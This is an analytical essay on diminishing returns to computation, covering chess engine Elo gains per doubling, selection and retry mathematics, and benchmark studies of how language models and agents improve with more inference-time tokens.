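With ordinary openings, 87% of the game pairs were level when Stockfish 14 had 240 seconds, and doubling its time again added 12 Elo. With lopsided openings, 39% were level and the same doubling added 42 Elo. The openings made little difference on the game-pair scale, where the gain per doubling fell slightly with one set and not at all with the other. Draws therefore account for much of the decline in ordinary Elo gains at this level.

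This helps to explain some very low recent figures. In matches published in March 2026, Stockfish 18 gained 12 points when it ran on two processor cores instead of one, and 22 points with four, although four cores let it examine four times as many positions per second. About nine games in ten were drawn. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, says that top programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, where they once gained about 70 points. One contributor replies that a program could then halve its time repeatedly without loss, which is plainly false. The same contributor accepts that, in any game, gains must become small once a program plays almost perfectly.

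Other Stockfish data also suggest that current programs still benefit from more time. The project gave 20% more time to one copy of each version from 5 to 17.1. The extra time was worth between 28 and 39 points in every version, and the newest versions gained only slightly less than the oldest, near the bottom of that range. In a separate tournament of very fast games, however, the benefit fell from 38 points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15, even with lopsided openings.

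A researcher who wants to know how much search improves the moves should correct for the compression caused by draws. An agent paid by results in ordinary games should not, because a better move that still leads to a draw earns it nothing extra. The 22 points from four cores raise such an agent's expected score from 50% to about 53%. If the prize were $1,000 and the players split it after a draw, the three extra cores together would be worth about $32 per game.

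### Playing against somebody else

Matches between copies of a program can exaggerate the benefit of search. Both copies evaluate positions the same way, so the one that searches deeper finds most of what its opponent finds and a little more. A different opponent has different strengths, and may win because of something that neither copy accounts for.

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) trained a small neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores lines of play and spends more effort on the promising ones. A copy with 3,200 explorations per move was 260 points stronger than one with 800 when the two played each other, but only 105 points stronger when measured against a fixed set of Stockfish opponents. The measurements were noisy, but the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that gains measured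 in self-play don't carry over directly to other opponents.

Kai Laskos, a frequent contributor to *Doubling of time control*, made several general claims there about the rating gain from doubling and the highest rating a program could reach, but withdrew them in 2020 because the results depend on the openings, the other players in the pool and how the rating formula treats draws. Laskos points out that even a perfect program might not have the top rating. It would never lose from a balanced position, but it might treat all drawing moves as equal. An imperfect program that set traps could therefore beat weak opponents more often.

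How much an agent gains from acquiring compute depends on the opponents it expects to meet. A chess program that already beats all of them has little to gain from doubling its search, regardless of how much the doubling would help against a copy of itself.

### Constant gains or shrinking gains?

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of computers adds the same number of rating points, so each extra computer adds less than the one before. Suppose every doubling adds 70 points. The second computer then adds 70 points, but the hundred-and-first adds only about one. On a graph of rating against number of computers, the curve looks almost flat there, and people often say that it has flattened, but going from 100 computers to 200 would still add 70 points.

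Thompson's account of Belle is open to this objection. In a 2005 interview, Thompson called the relation between speed and rating "asymptotic", but added that Belle was still on the steep part of the curve and that it was impossible to tell where it would level off. Thompson does not seem to have returned to the question with deeper searches, and twenty games per match were hardly enough to distinguish a slowly shrinking gain from a constant one.

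The word "saturation" causes similar confusion. A contributor to *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* uses it to describe the program Gaviota, which gained more than 125 Elo points per doubling in very short searches and about 125 in longer ones. The gain per doubling had levelled off, but the rating was still rising steadily, along a fairly steep logarithmic curve.

Alsakka's neural network also showed roughly logarithmic returns. Its rating rose from 2,734 with 800 explorations per move to 2,967 after four doublings, with gains of 46, 59, 64 and 64 points. Each rating had an error of between 76 and 115 points, however, so these results don't show whether the gain per doubling was constant. They do show that the program improved overall, because the four doublings together added 233 points with an error of about 140, or an average of about 25 to 95 points per doubling.

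The longer and more precise series are harder to reconcile with constant gains. Houdini's gain per doubling fell by almost three quarters over a 2,000-fold increase in search, and Komodo's fell by nearly two thirds over a 256-fold increase. Draws cannot explain the whole decline, because Houdini's gain had already dropped from 303 points to 179 by 64,000 positions per move, where its estimated rating was below 2,500 and draws are much less common. In the game databases that *Experiments* analyses, programs draw 29% of their games overall, compared with 67% among those rated around 3,400.

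"Go-deep" experiments also provide evidence that doesn't depend on game results. The researcher has a program analyse a set of positions to increasing depths and records how often its preferred move changes. Steenhuisen (2005) did this with the program Crafty, in searches of up to 20 plies. The chance that another ply would produce a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions near the end of the game. Since a search that leaves the choice unchanged doesn't help the player, this is direct evidence that extra computation becomes less valuable as depth increases, and draws can't compress the effect as they can in game results. The measure is incomplete because some changes of move matter far more than others.

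Guid and Bratko (2007) used Crafty, Rybka and Shredder to analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for the player and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, which scores positions at the end of each line. The phase of the game and the number of pieces left also had some effect. An average gain per doubling therefore combines positions where the extra time matters a great deal with many where it doesn't help.

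Extrapolating the decline is risky. In the Komodo thread, one contributor fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and predicted that the next four doublings would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. But that type of curve has a built-in ceiling, so fitting it to almost any data would have predicted one. The measurements also roughly fit a pattern in which each gain is 14% smaller than the one before, which would make the next four gains 44, 38, 33 and 28 points.

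Over two or three doublings, assuming a constant gain is accurate enough for most purposes, and 50 to 100 points per doubling is a reasonable estimate for programs of the 2010s at moderate speeds. Over ten doublings, that assumption greatly overestimates the improvement, at least for programs playing copies of themselves from ordinary openings. The gain per doubling shrinks partly because of draws, which may account for most of the shrinkage in the strongest current programs. Even if the gain were constant, each doubling would require adding as much compute as the program already uses, so at a fixed price per computer, each equal gain would cost twice as much as the one before.

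## Why do steady gains usually need multiplied computation?

In many other kinds of computation, as in chess, steady gains require larger and larger additions of compute. This can happen because each step forward multiplies the work, or because the easy gains come first and the remaining ones are harder.

### Looking further ahead

If a player has b possible moves at each turn, a search d plies deep has to examine about b^d positions. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of ten moves per turn. Looking four plies ahead then takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six plies ahead takes a million. A program that can examine C positions reaches a depth of:

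*d = log C / log b*

With ten possible moves per turn, doubling the compute C adds 0.30 of a ply, whether the program was searching a thousand positions or a billion. Adding a whole ply takes ten times the compute.

A better search method can increase the gain from each doubling of compute. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. At best, it halves the exponent, so the program examines about b^(d/2) positions and each doubling adds 0.60 of a ply. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) contrasts this with an improvement that only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, which helps once but doesn't increase the gain from later doublings. Even with pruning, depth grows only with the logarithm of compute. If each ply adds less strength than the last, as it eventually does in chess, strength grows even more slowly.

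### Picking the best of many options

Suppose an engineer has a program that generates engine designs at random and a test that always identifies the most efficient one. The designs' efficiencies follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Designs generated | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected efficiency of the best |
|---|---|---|
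| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 33.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 36.5% |

The first nine extra designs add 3.1 points, the next 90 add 1.9 and the next 900 add 1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of designs adds less than the one before, so the total gain grows more slowly than logarithmically. For large N, the expected best of N designs is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

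Steady gains usually need multiplied computation because exceptional designs become rare very quickly. About one design in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the average, one in 740 is at least three, and one in 32,000 is at least four. Going from two to three takes about 17 times as many designs, and going from three to four takes about 43 times as many.

Other distributions give very different returns. If efficiencies were spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the best of ten designs would on average be 91% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, and further designs could add very little. At the other extreme, if options worth twice as much are a quarter as common at every level of value, quadrupling the number of options doubles the expected value of the best one.

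### Trying again until something works

Some tasks have only right and wrong answers, such as finding a password or a valid proof. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker recognizes a correct answer, the chance of success within k attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

With p at 10%, this chance is 10% after one attempt, 34% after four, 81% after 16 and 97% after 32. An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so the second adds 9 percentage points and the third adds 8.1. Progress is still fast, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially and drops below 1% after 44 attempts.

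Succeeding through repeated attempts takes a lot of computation when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is low. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 7 attempts when p is 10%, 69 when it is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%.

Real attempts are often not independent. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), AI agents retried image tasks after failing. They had solved about 62% of the tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. Independent attempts with a 62% chance each would have solved 86% after two and more than 99% after five. The agents fell short partly because their plans after the third attempt mostly reused earlier steps with small changes. The tasks that remain after a first attempt also tend to be harder, which probably contributed.

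### Easy and hard problems together

Returns can be slow even when every attempt is independent, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of problem, which a program solves on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its attempts, respectively.

| Attempts at each problem | Easy problems solved | Medium problems solved | Hard problems solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
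| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The program solves the easy problems within 100 attempts. By then it is making rapid progress on the medium ones, and later it does the same on the hard ones. The average therefore rises by 20 to 30 points with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is close to logarithmic growth.

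Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this idea to solve a puzzle about language models. Earlier researchers had let models make many attempts at each problem in a set. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare, fell as a power law. It was proportional to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant, so each doubling of attempts reduced it by the same fraction. But the formula for repeated attempts predicts a much faster, exponential fall.

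Schaeffer and colleagues examined how the Pythia models, a family of open language models, performed on 128 mathematics problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, but the average followed a power law because a small share of the problems had extremely low success rates. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero, and, under mild assumptions, only then.

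The simplest case is a set of problems whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Here b is 1, so halving the failure rate takes about twice as many attempts. If more of the problems were very hard, b might be 0.3, and halving the failure rate would take about ten times as many attempts.

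Training can change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which some problems have inherently variable answers that are hard to match. A poorly trained model also fails on many problems of moderate difficulty. More training data removes those failures, which raises b and makes extra attempts more productive, until b reaches a limit that depends only on the inherently hard problems. Levi recommends spending compute on training until b stops rising, and then on extra attempts.

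Levi found the same rise and levelling off in an image-classification task and in a small language model trained on up to 6,309 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. However, the theory treats problem difficulty as fixed. Levi acknowledges that a stronger model might make a task effectively simpler, which would raise the limit.

### Tasks where compute goes further

The returns to compute depend on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. A table in *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), a standard textbook on hard computational problems, compares the largest problems that present and faster computers could solve in an hour. The version below assumes that the present computer can handle problems of size 100.

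| Steps needed for size n | Size solvable on a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| proportional to n | 100,000 |
| proportional to n² | about 3,160 |
| proportional to n³ | 1,000 |
| proportional to 2^n | about 110 |

An example from the top row is finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences* (Salavatipour and Yu, 2025) describes a method whose expected running time is proportional to the size of the network, so doubling the compute doubles the size of network it can handle.

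The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. The known methods that always find the best tour take exponentially many steps in the worst case. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) classed 31% of the algorithm families they studied as exponential. But Garey and Johnson note that some methods that are exponential in the worst case, including a popular one for planning the use of resources, usually run quickly in practice.

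For some tasks, mathematicians can rule out a fast method. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square table of numbers, by formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. There are methods for the determinant whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 that no such method exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for a table with n rows and n columns, so doubling the compute allows for about one more row and column.

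Weather forecasting lies in between. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and Thompson, Ge and Manso explain that doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute.

### Compute and progress in five fields

Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, worked with Ge and Manso to collect historical records of performance and computing power in five fields and fit a line to each field's data. He is a different person from Ken Thompson, who helped build Belle.

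| Field | Gain associated with ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | drilling success up by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

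Steady progress was possible because compute grew exponentially. The compute used for chess rose by 38% a year, which would add 34 Elo a year at 242 Elo per tenfold increase. Ratings actually rose by about 38 Elo a year. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, so their data do not establish that returns are exactly logarithmic. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute improves performance by 12%.

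Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. Here "explains" means that the fitted line accounts for that share of the variation. The share would be just as high if something else had improved in step with compute and caused much of the progress.

Better algorithms could account for some of the gains. MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* reports that, for large problems, 43% of algorithm families improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* argues that the similar rates suggest a common cause. These rates do not apply directly to chess or weather forecasting, which lack the precisely defined problems and provably best answers that the 2021 article *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* required for its comparisons. But Thompson and colleagues cite evidence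 of a large algorithmic gain in chess, where a modern program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. When algorithms and machines improve in the same years, the fitted line includes the gains from algorithms in the effect of compute.

Thompson's main defence is that engineers in these fields test the effect of compute directly. He says in MIT News' *Q&A* that weather forecasters run a model for twice as long, check that the forecast improves, and then buy a machine fast enough to do the same calculation on time. Forecasts also improved sharply when the US weather agency installed larger computers. But he also says in the interview that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit faster machines, so the estimates measure the combined effect of more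 compute and the redesign that went with it.

A stricter statistical test compares changes in compute with changes in performance, so that two trends do not look related merely because both rise steadily. In Go, the estimate held up fairly well, at 209 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. In chess, it fell to 93 Elo with a standard error of 55, too uncertain to rule out zero, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation. In weather forecasting, the effect was statistically significant for three-day forecasts but not for four- to seven-day forecasts. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test may be too strict, because programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

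Matches between copies of one chess program give better evidence because the algorithm stays the same. A gain of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computation is about 73 per doubling, which is within the range measured in such matches for 2010s programs at moderate speeds.

A comparable experiment on proteins found a much smaller effect. The Rosetta@home project ran its own prediction method with increasing amounts of compute. The regression table shows gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase, although the accompanying text gives them as 3% to 8%. If the table is correct, the gain on the hardest proteins was about a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the historical comparison, which used the same kind of proteins and only five prediction systems.

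The oil estimate is the least reliable. It covers only BP, because Thompson and colleagues discarded the data on three other companies as too sparse or too erratic. It also depends on separating the benefit of compute from an estimated fall of 14 points a year in drilling success as the easy sites ran out. The two effects are hard to separate because BP's compute grew so steadily that the calendar year alone predicts 94% of its variation (on a logarithmic scale).

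The direct tests give good reason to believe that extra compute improved performance in these fields, but they don't support the claim that compute was responsible for 49% to 94% of the progress.

### The choice of scale

Whether returns look steady, shrinking or growing also depends on the units. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent, each doubling of its computers adds 70 Elo, and each computer costs $50 to rent. For simplicity, there are no draws.

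| Computers | Rating advantage | Chance of winning one game | Cost of each percentage point gained in the last doubling | Chance of winning ten games in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | – | 0.1% |
| 2 | 70 | 60% | $5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 140 | 69% | $11 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 210 | 77% | $25 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 280 | 83% | $63 | 16% |
| 32 | 350 | 88% | $164 | 29% |
| 64 | 420 | 92% | $447 | 43% |

The rating rises by the same amount with each doubling of computation, while the chance of winning a game rises by less and less. By the last row, gaining an extra percentage point takes about 90 times as much computation as it did at the start.

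Gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) makes this point about the share of tasks that a series of AI systems can solve, when each system solves everything its predecessor did. Since the share cannot exceed 100%, at most ten steps can add ten percentage points each. A curve that flattens on such a test may therefore reflect the ceiling rather than a weaker effect of compute.

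If a player gets a prize only for winning ten games in a row, however, each doubling in the table adds more to the chance of the prize than the one before. Even the gain from a single extra computer rises at first, from 0.5 percentage points for the second computer to an average of 1.2 for each of the fifth to eighth. It then falls to an average of 0.4 for each of the last 32.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply similar reasoning to long tasks that fail if any step goes wrong. If an AI system gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is:

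*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A system that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing one of about 138 steps. The improvement doubles the length of the task, even though half a percentage point looks negligible on a test of single steps. If customers pay by the length of task completed, as employers often pay people for their time, the single-step test would badly understate the improvement's value. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy often fell during a task, so the lengths are only illustrative.

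Measuring gains by task length does not by itself remove diminishing returns. If ten times the compute halves the error rate, it roughly doubles the length of task that the system can complete. Each doubling of compute then adds more steps than the last, but each extra unit of compute still adds fewer steps than the one before.

Some goals have a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query to an AI system could solve an open research problem when a $100 query could not. Someone who wants only that solution would get nothing from the cheaper query, however well its answer scored on a test of partial progress.

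A small gain can also be worth paying for when the stakes are high. Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore oil well at $650 million. If a dry well wastes the whole amount, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 million per well, enough to pay for a lot of computing.

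## How much do language models gain from thinking longer?

Inference-time compute is the compute a trained model uses while answering. Every token a language model writes takes computation, so the simplest way to use more is to let the model write more. It can reason at greater length before it answers. It can also make several separate attempts, and a test, a vote or another model then picks the answer. A model working as an agent can run programs, look at the results and correct its mistakes over hundreds of steps.

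Interest in giving models more compute to answer each question grew quickly in 2024. OpenAI published a chart on which its o1 model's accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the compute used per question, and Charlie Snell and colleagues argued that this extra compute can help more than a larger model. Researchers have since tested many more models and kinds of task. The gains they found range from almost nothing to the difference between failing and finishing a job that takes a human expert 20 hours.

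### Low, medium and high effort

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 publicly downloadable models on five sets of questions. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the models tested, on four of those sets.

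| Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Going from low to high effort added 37 percentage points on AIME and less than one on school arithmetic, where the model already got 92% right at low effort. AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain from medium to high effort was seven more correct answers in a single run, some of which could be luck.

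Across all 19 models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used per question, then levelled off. It levelled off below 10^16 operations per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, but only at much higher amounts on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Prucs and colleagues conclude that thinking longer cannot help a model solve a problem beyond its abilities. But each point on their curves is a different model, so the levelling off may partly reflect the limits of the best models available. The gpt-oss scores compare the same model at different settings, and on AIME they were still rising at the highest setting.

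The study also found that 97% of the models used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so someone who pays by the token pays more for wrong answers. Hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

### The price of each percentage point

The philosopher Toby Ord has written several essays on what these gains cost. In the essay for Forethought, he points out that charts like OpenAI's have a logarithmic scale for compute, so a straight line on them means logarithmic returns. He also points out that the lines look just as straight for brute force, in which a model tries each problem hundreds or thousands of times and a checker picks out any correct answer. This holds for success rates between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line is not evidence that a model uses its extra compute cleverly.

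Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with the earlier model that he assumes it was built on. On the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test, the newer model was 6 points more accurate when it wrote the same number of tokens as the earlier model. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. The two gains were 4 and 45 points on a practice version of AIME, and 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond.

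If the shortest answer on MATH costs one cent and each further point multiplies the cost by the same factor, that factor is the 28th root of 30, or about 1.13.

| Points gained | Cost of an answer | Average price of each of the last seven points | Value of a correct answer at which those points pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cent | – | – |
| 7 | 2.3 cents | 0.19 cents | $0.19 |
| 14 | 5.5 cents | 0.45 cents | $0.45 |
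| 21 | 12.8 cents | 1.05 cents | $1.05 |
| 28 | 30 cents | 2.45 cents | $2.45 |

The last column is 100 times the price of a point, which gives the cost of one more right answer. The 28th point alone costs 3.4 cents, about 27 times as much as the first. It is still worth buying if a right answer is worth more than $3.40, which is a small amount for most professional work.

A correct answer can need to be worth far more to justify the extra compute. OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find simple, at a cost first estimated at $20 per puzzle. With much more compute, it scored 88% at about $3,000 per puzzle. Each of those 12 points added nearly $250 to the cost of a puzzle, so the extra compute would pay only if a correct solution were worth at least about $25,000. A person could solve the same puzzle for $3. Ord (2025) later reported that the lower estimate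 had risen from $20 to $200. If the higher estimate rose in proportion, each point would cost even more.

### Longer problems

A model that can add ten numbers may fail with a hundred. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how fast success falls as a problem grows. They tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets are properly nested, saying whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems of each size.

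The chance of success fell exponentially with size. Ignoring lucky guesses and mistakes on the very smallest problems, it was roughly:

*Chance of success = e^(−n/ν)*

Here n is the number of items and ν measures the model's ability. The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest has 70 billion. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. For a list of 100 numbers, the formula gives the smallest model a 2% chance of success and the largest a 76% chance.

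Correct answers also got longer as the problems grew, but much more slowly, following a power law. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. A successful run on a large problem therefore doesn't take very much computation, but successful runs become rare as problems grow. If its attempts were independent, the smallest model would, by the formula, need about 7 attempts on average to add 50 numbers correctly, 44 for 100 numbers and nearly 2,000 for 200.

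Doubling the number of parameters raised ν by about 61% on addition, so larger models could handle longer problems, with diminishing returns. Laber and colleagues found no strong evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a correct answer, though the uncertainty is considerable. In the item-finding task, the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in tokens to a 19% rise for each doubling of parameters. A larger model does more computation per token, so if it writes as many tokens as a smaller one, its correct answers take more compute.

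These results describe models that work everything out in text. An agent that can run a program would add 500 numbers correctly using very little compute, so the exponential fall does not apply directly to agents with tools.

### Agents with millions of tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the largest tests of agents. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than such tests usually allow. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

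The table compares results at the usual token limit, or the upper end of the usual range, with results at the raised limit. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the limit.

| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
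| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain per doubling matters because the increase in the limit differed between benchmarks. TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points, compared with 11.7 on FrontierMath, but the TerminalBench limit rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

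On the two software tests, most of the improvement comes before the usual token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%.

The scoring favours extra compute because it counts a run as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. An agent that has to commit to one answer without being told whether it is right should therefore expect smaller gains than those in the table.

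AISI's security tests set higher limits, of 50 million and 100 million tokens. In a set of short hacking exercises, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the exercises took at least 10 million tokens to solve. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

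### How much longer a task can more tokens buy?

Some researchers avoid the ceiling on success rates by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. The independent evaluator METR calls this length the model's time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

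AISI estimated 80% time horizons for its short hacking exercises. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A twentyfold increase in the limit therefore lengthened the horizon sevenfold, or by about 57% per doubling. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest exercise takes 12 hours.

Some of this token use simply reflects the amount of work in a task. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking exercises, and looked up the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each one. That minimum grew in proportion to the time a human needs, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1, a task that takes a human twice as long takes twice the tokens. The comparison excludes tasks that no agent completed, so it shows how many tokens a success takes but not whether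 using more tokens would produce one.

In METR's data, costs rise more steeply near the limit of a model's ability. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed about $13 for each hour of human work to reach a horizon of 45 minutes, and $120 an hour to reach two hours. A human software engineer also costs $120 an hour, but that rate stays about the same however long the task is. For GPT-5, the shorter task cost roughly $10 and the longer one $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

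These hourly figures are probably too high. METR had to estimate the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. The chart also plots a spending limit that applies to every task. A run that finishes a two-hour task early may spend a small fraction of the limit, so dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the usual hourly cost of such a task. The shape of the curves is more reliable than the prices, and every AI agent's curve eventually flattened.

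Evaluators often give a model enough tokens for its score to level off, then report that score. METR (2026) notes that this score is not well defined if performance keeps improving with more tokens, which may be the case for the newest models on the hardest tasks.

### Research calculations for a few dollars

Some very difficult work has become cheap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. Five AI agents each attempted every problem once, with their models at the highest effort settings. The agents could search the web and run programs.

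| Model | Problems solved, out of 50 | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.7 million | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12.1 million | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 20.5 million | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19.4 million | $6.23 |

Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. The only problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the other four agents failed it too.

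DeepSeek used about 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 22 fewer problems. Most of both models' tokens were text the agent reread at each step, but DeepSeek also wrote 25 times as much. Token count is therefore a poor predictor of success across different models. A weaker model may use more tokens because it tries approaches that fail and has to start again.

Nearly every agent ran at maximum effort, so the experiment does not show how well each one would have scored with less. The problems also have definite answers and known methods. Chandra and colleagues stress that choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation come earlier in research, and that current agents are much worse at both.

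### Which tasks respond to more compute?

Extra compute helps most on tasks the model solves some of the time. When a checker recognizes correct answers, a second independent attempt raises the success rate by 25 percentage points if the model succeeds half the time, but by only about one point if it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

The tests follow this pattern fairly well. The gpt-oss model had almost nothing to gain on school arithmetic, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of its longest hacking exercises with only 2.5 million tokens. At the other extreme, an older model, Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before its tokens ran out because it was too weak for the remaining steps.

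An agent with a very low chance of success on each attempt can still gain a lot from thousands of attempts, but only if that chance is above zero and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a hacking exercise ends when the agent finds a hidden piece of text, but medical advice has no such test. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that being able to submit again added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it was not.

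HealthBench complicates this explanation. Scores improved when models could revise their first answer, but most of the gain came within three submissions, and continuing for millions of tokens after that didn't help.

### Limits or good value?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these curves. Prucs and colleagues emphasize the point where accuracy stops rising, and Ord expects the longest tasks to be impractically expensive when models can first complete them. AISI's researchers emphasize that many tests stop while the model is still improving, and that performance may level off because of time limits or because models handle long records poorly.

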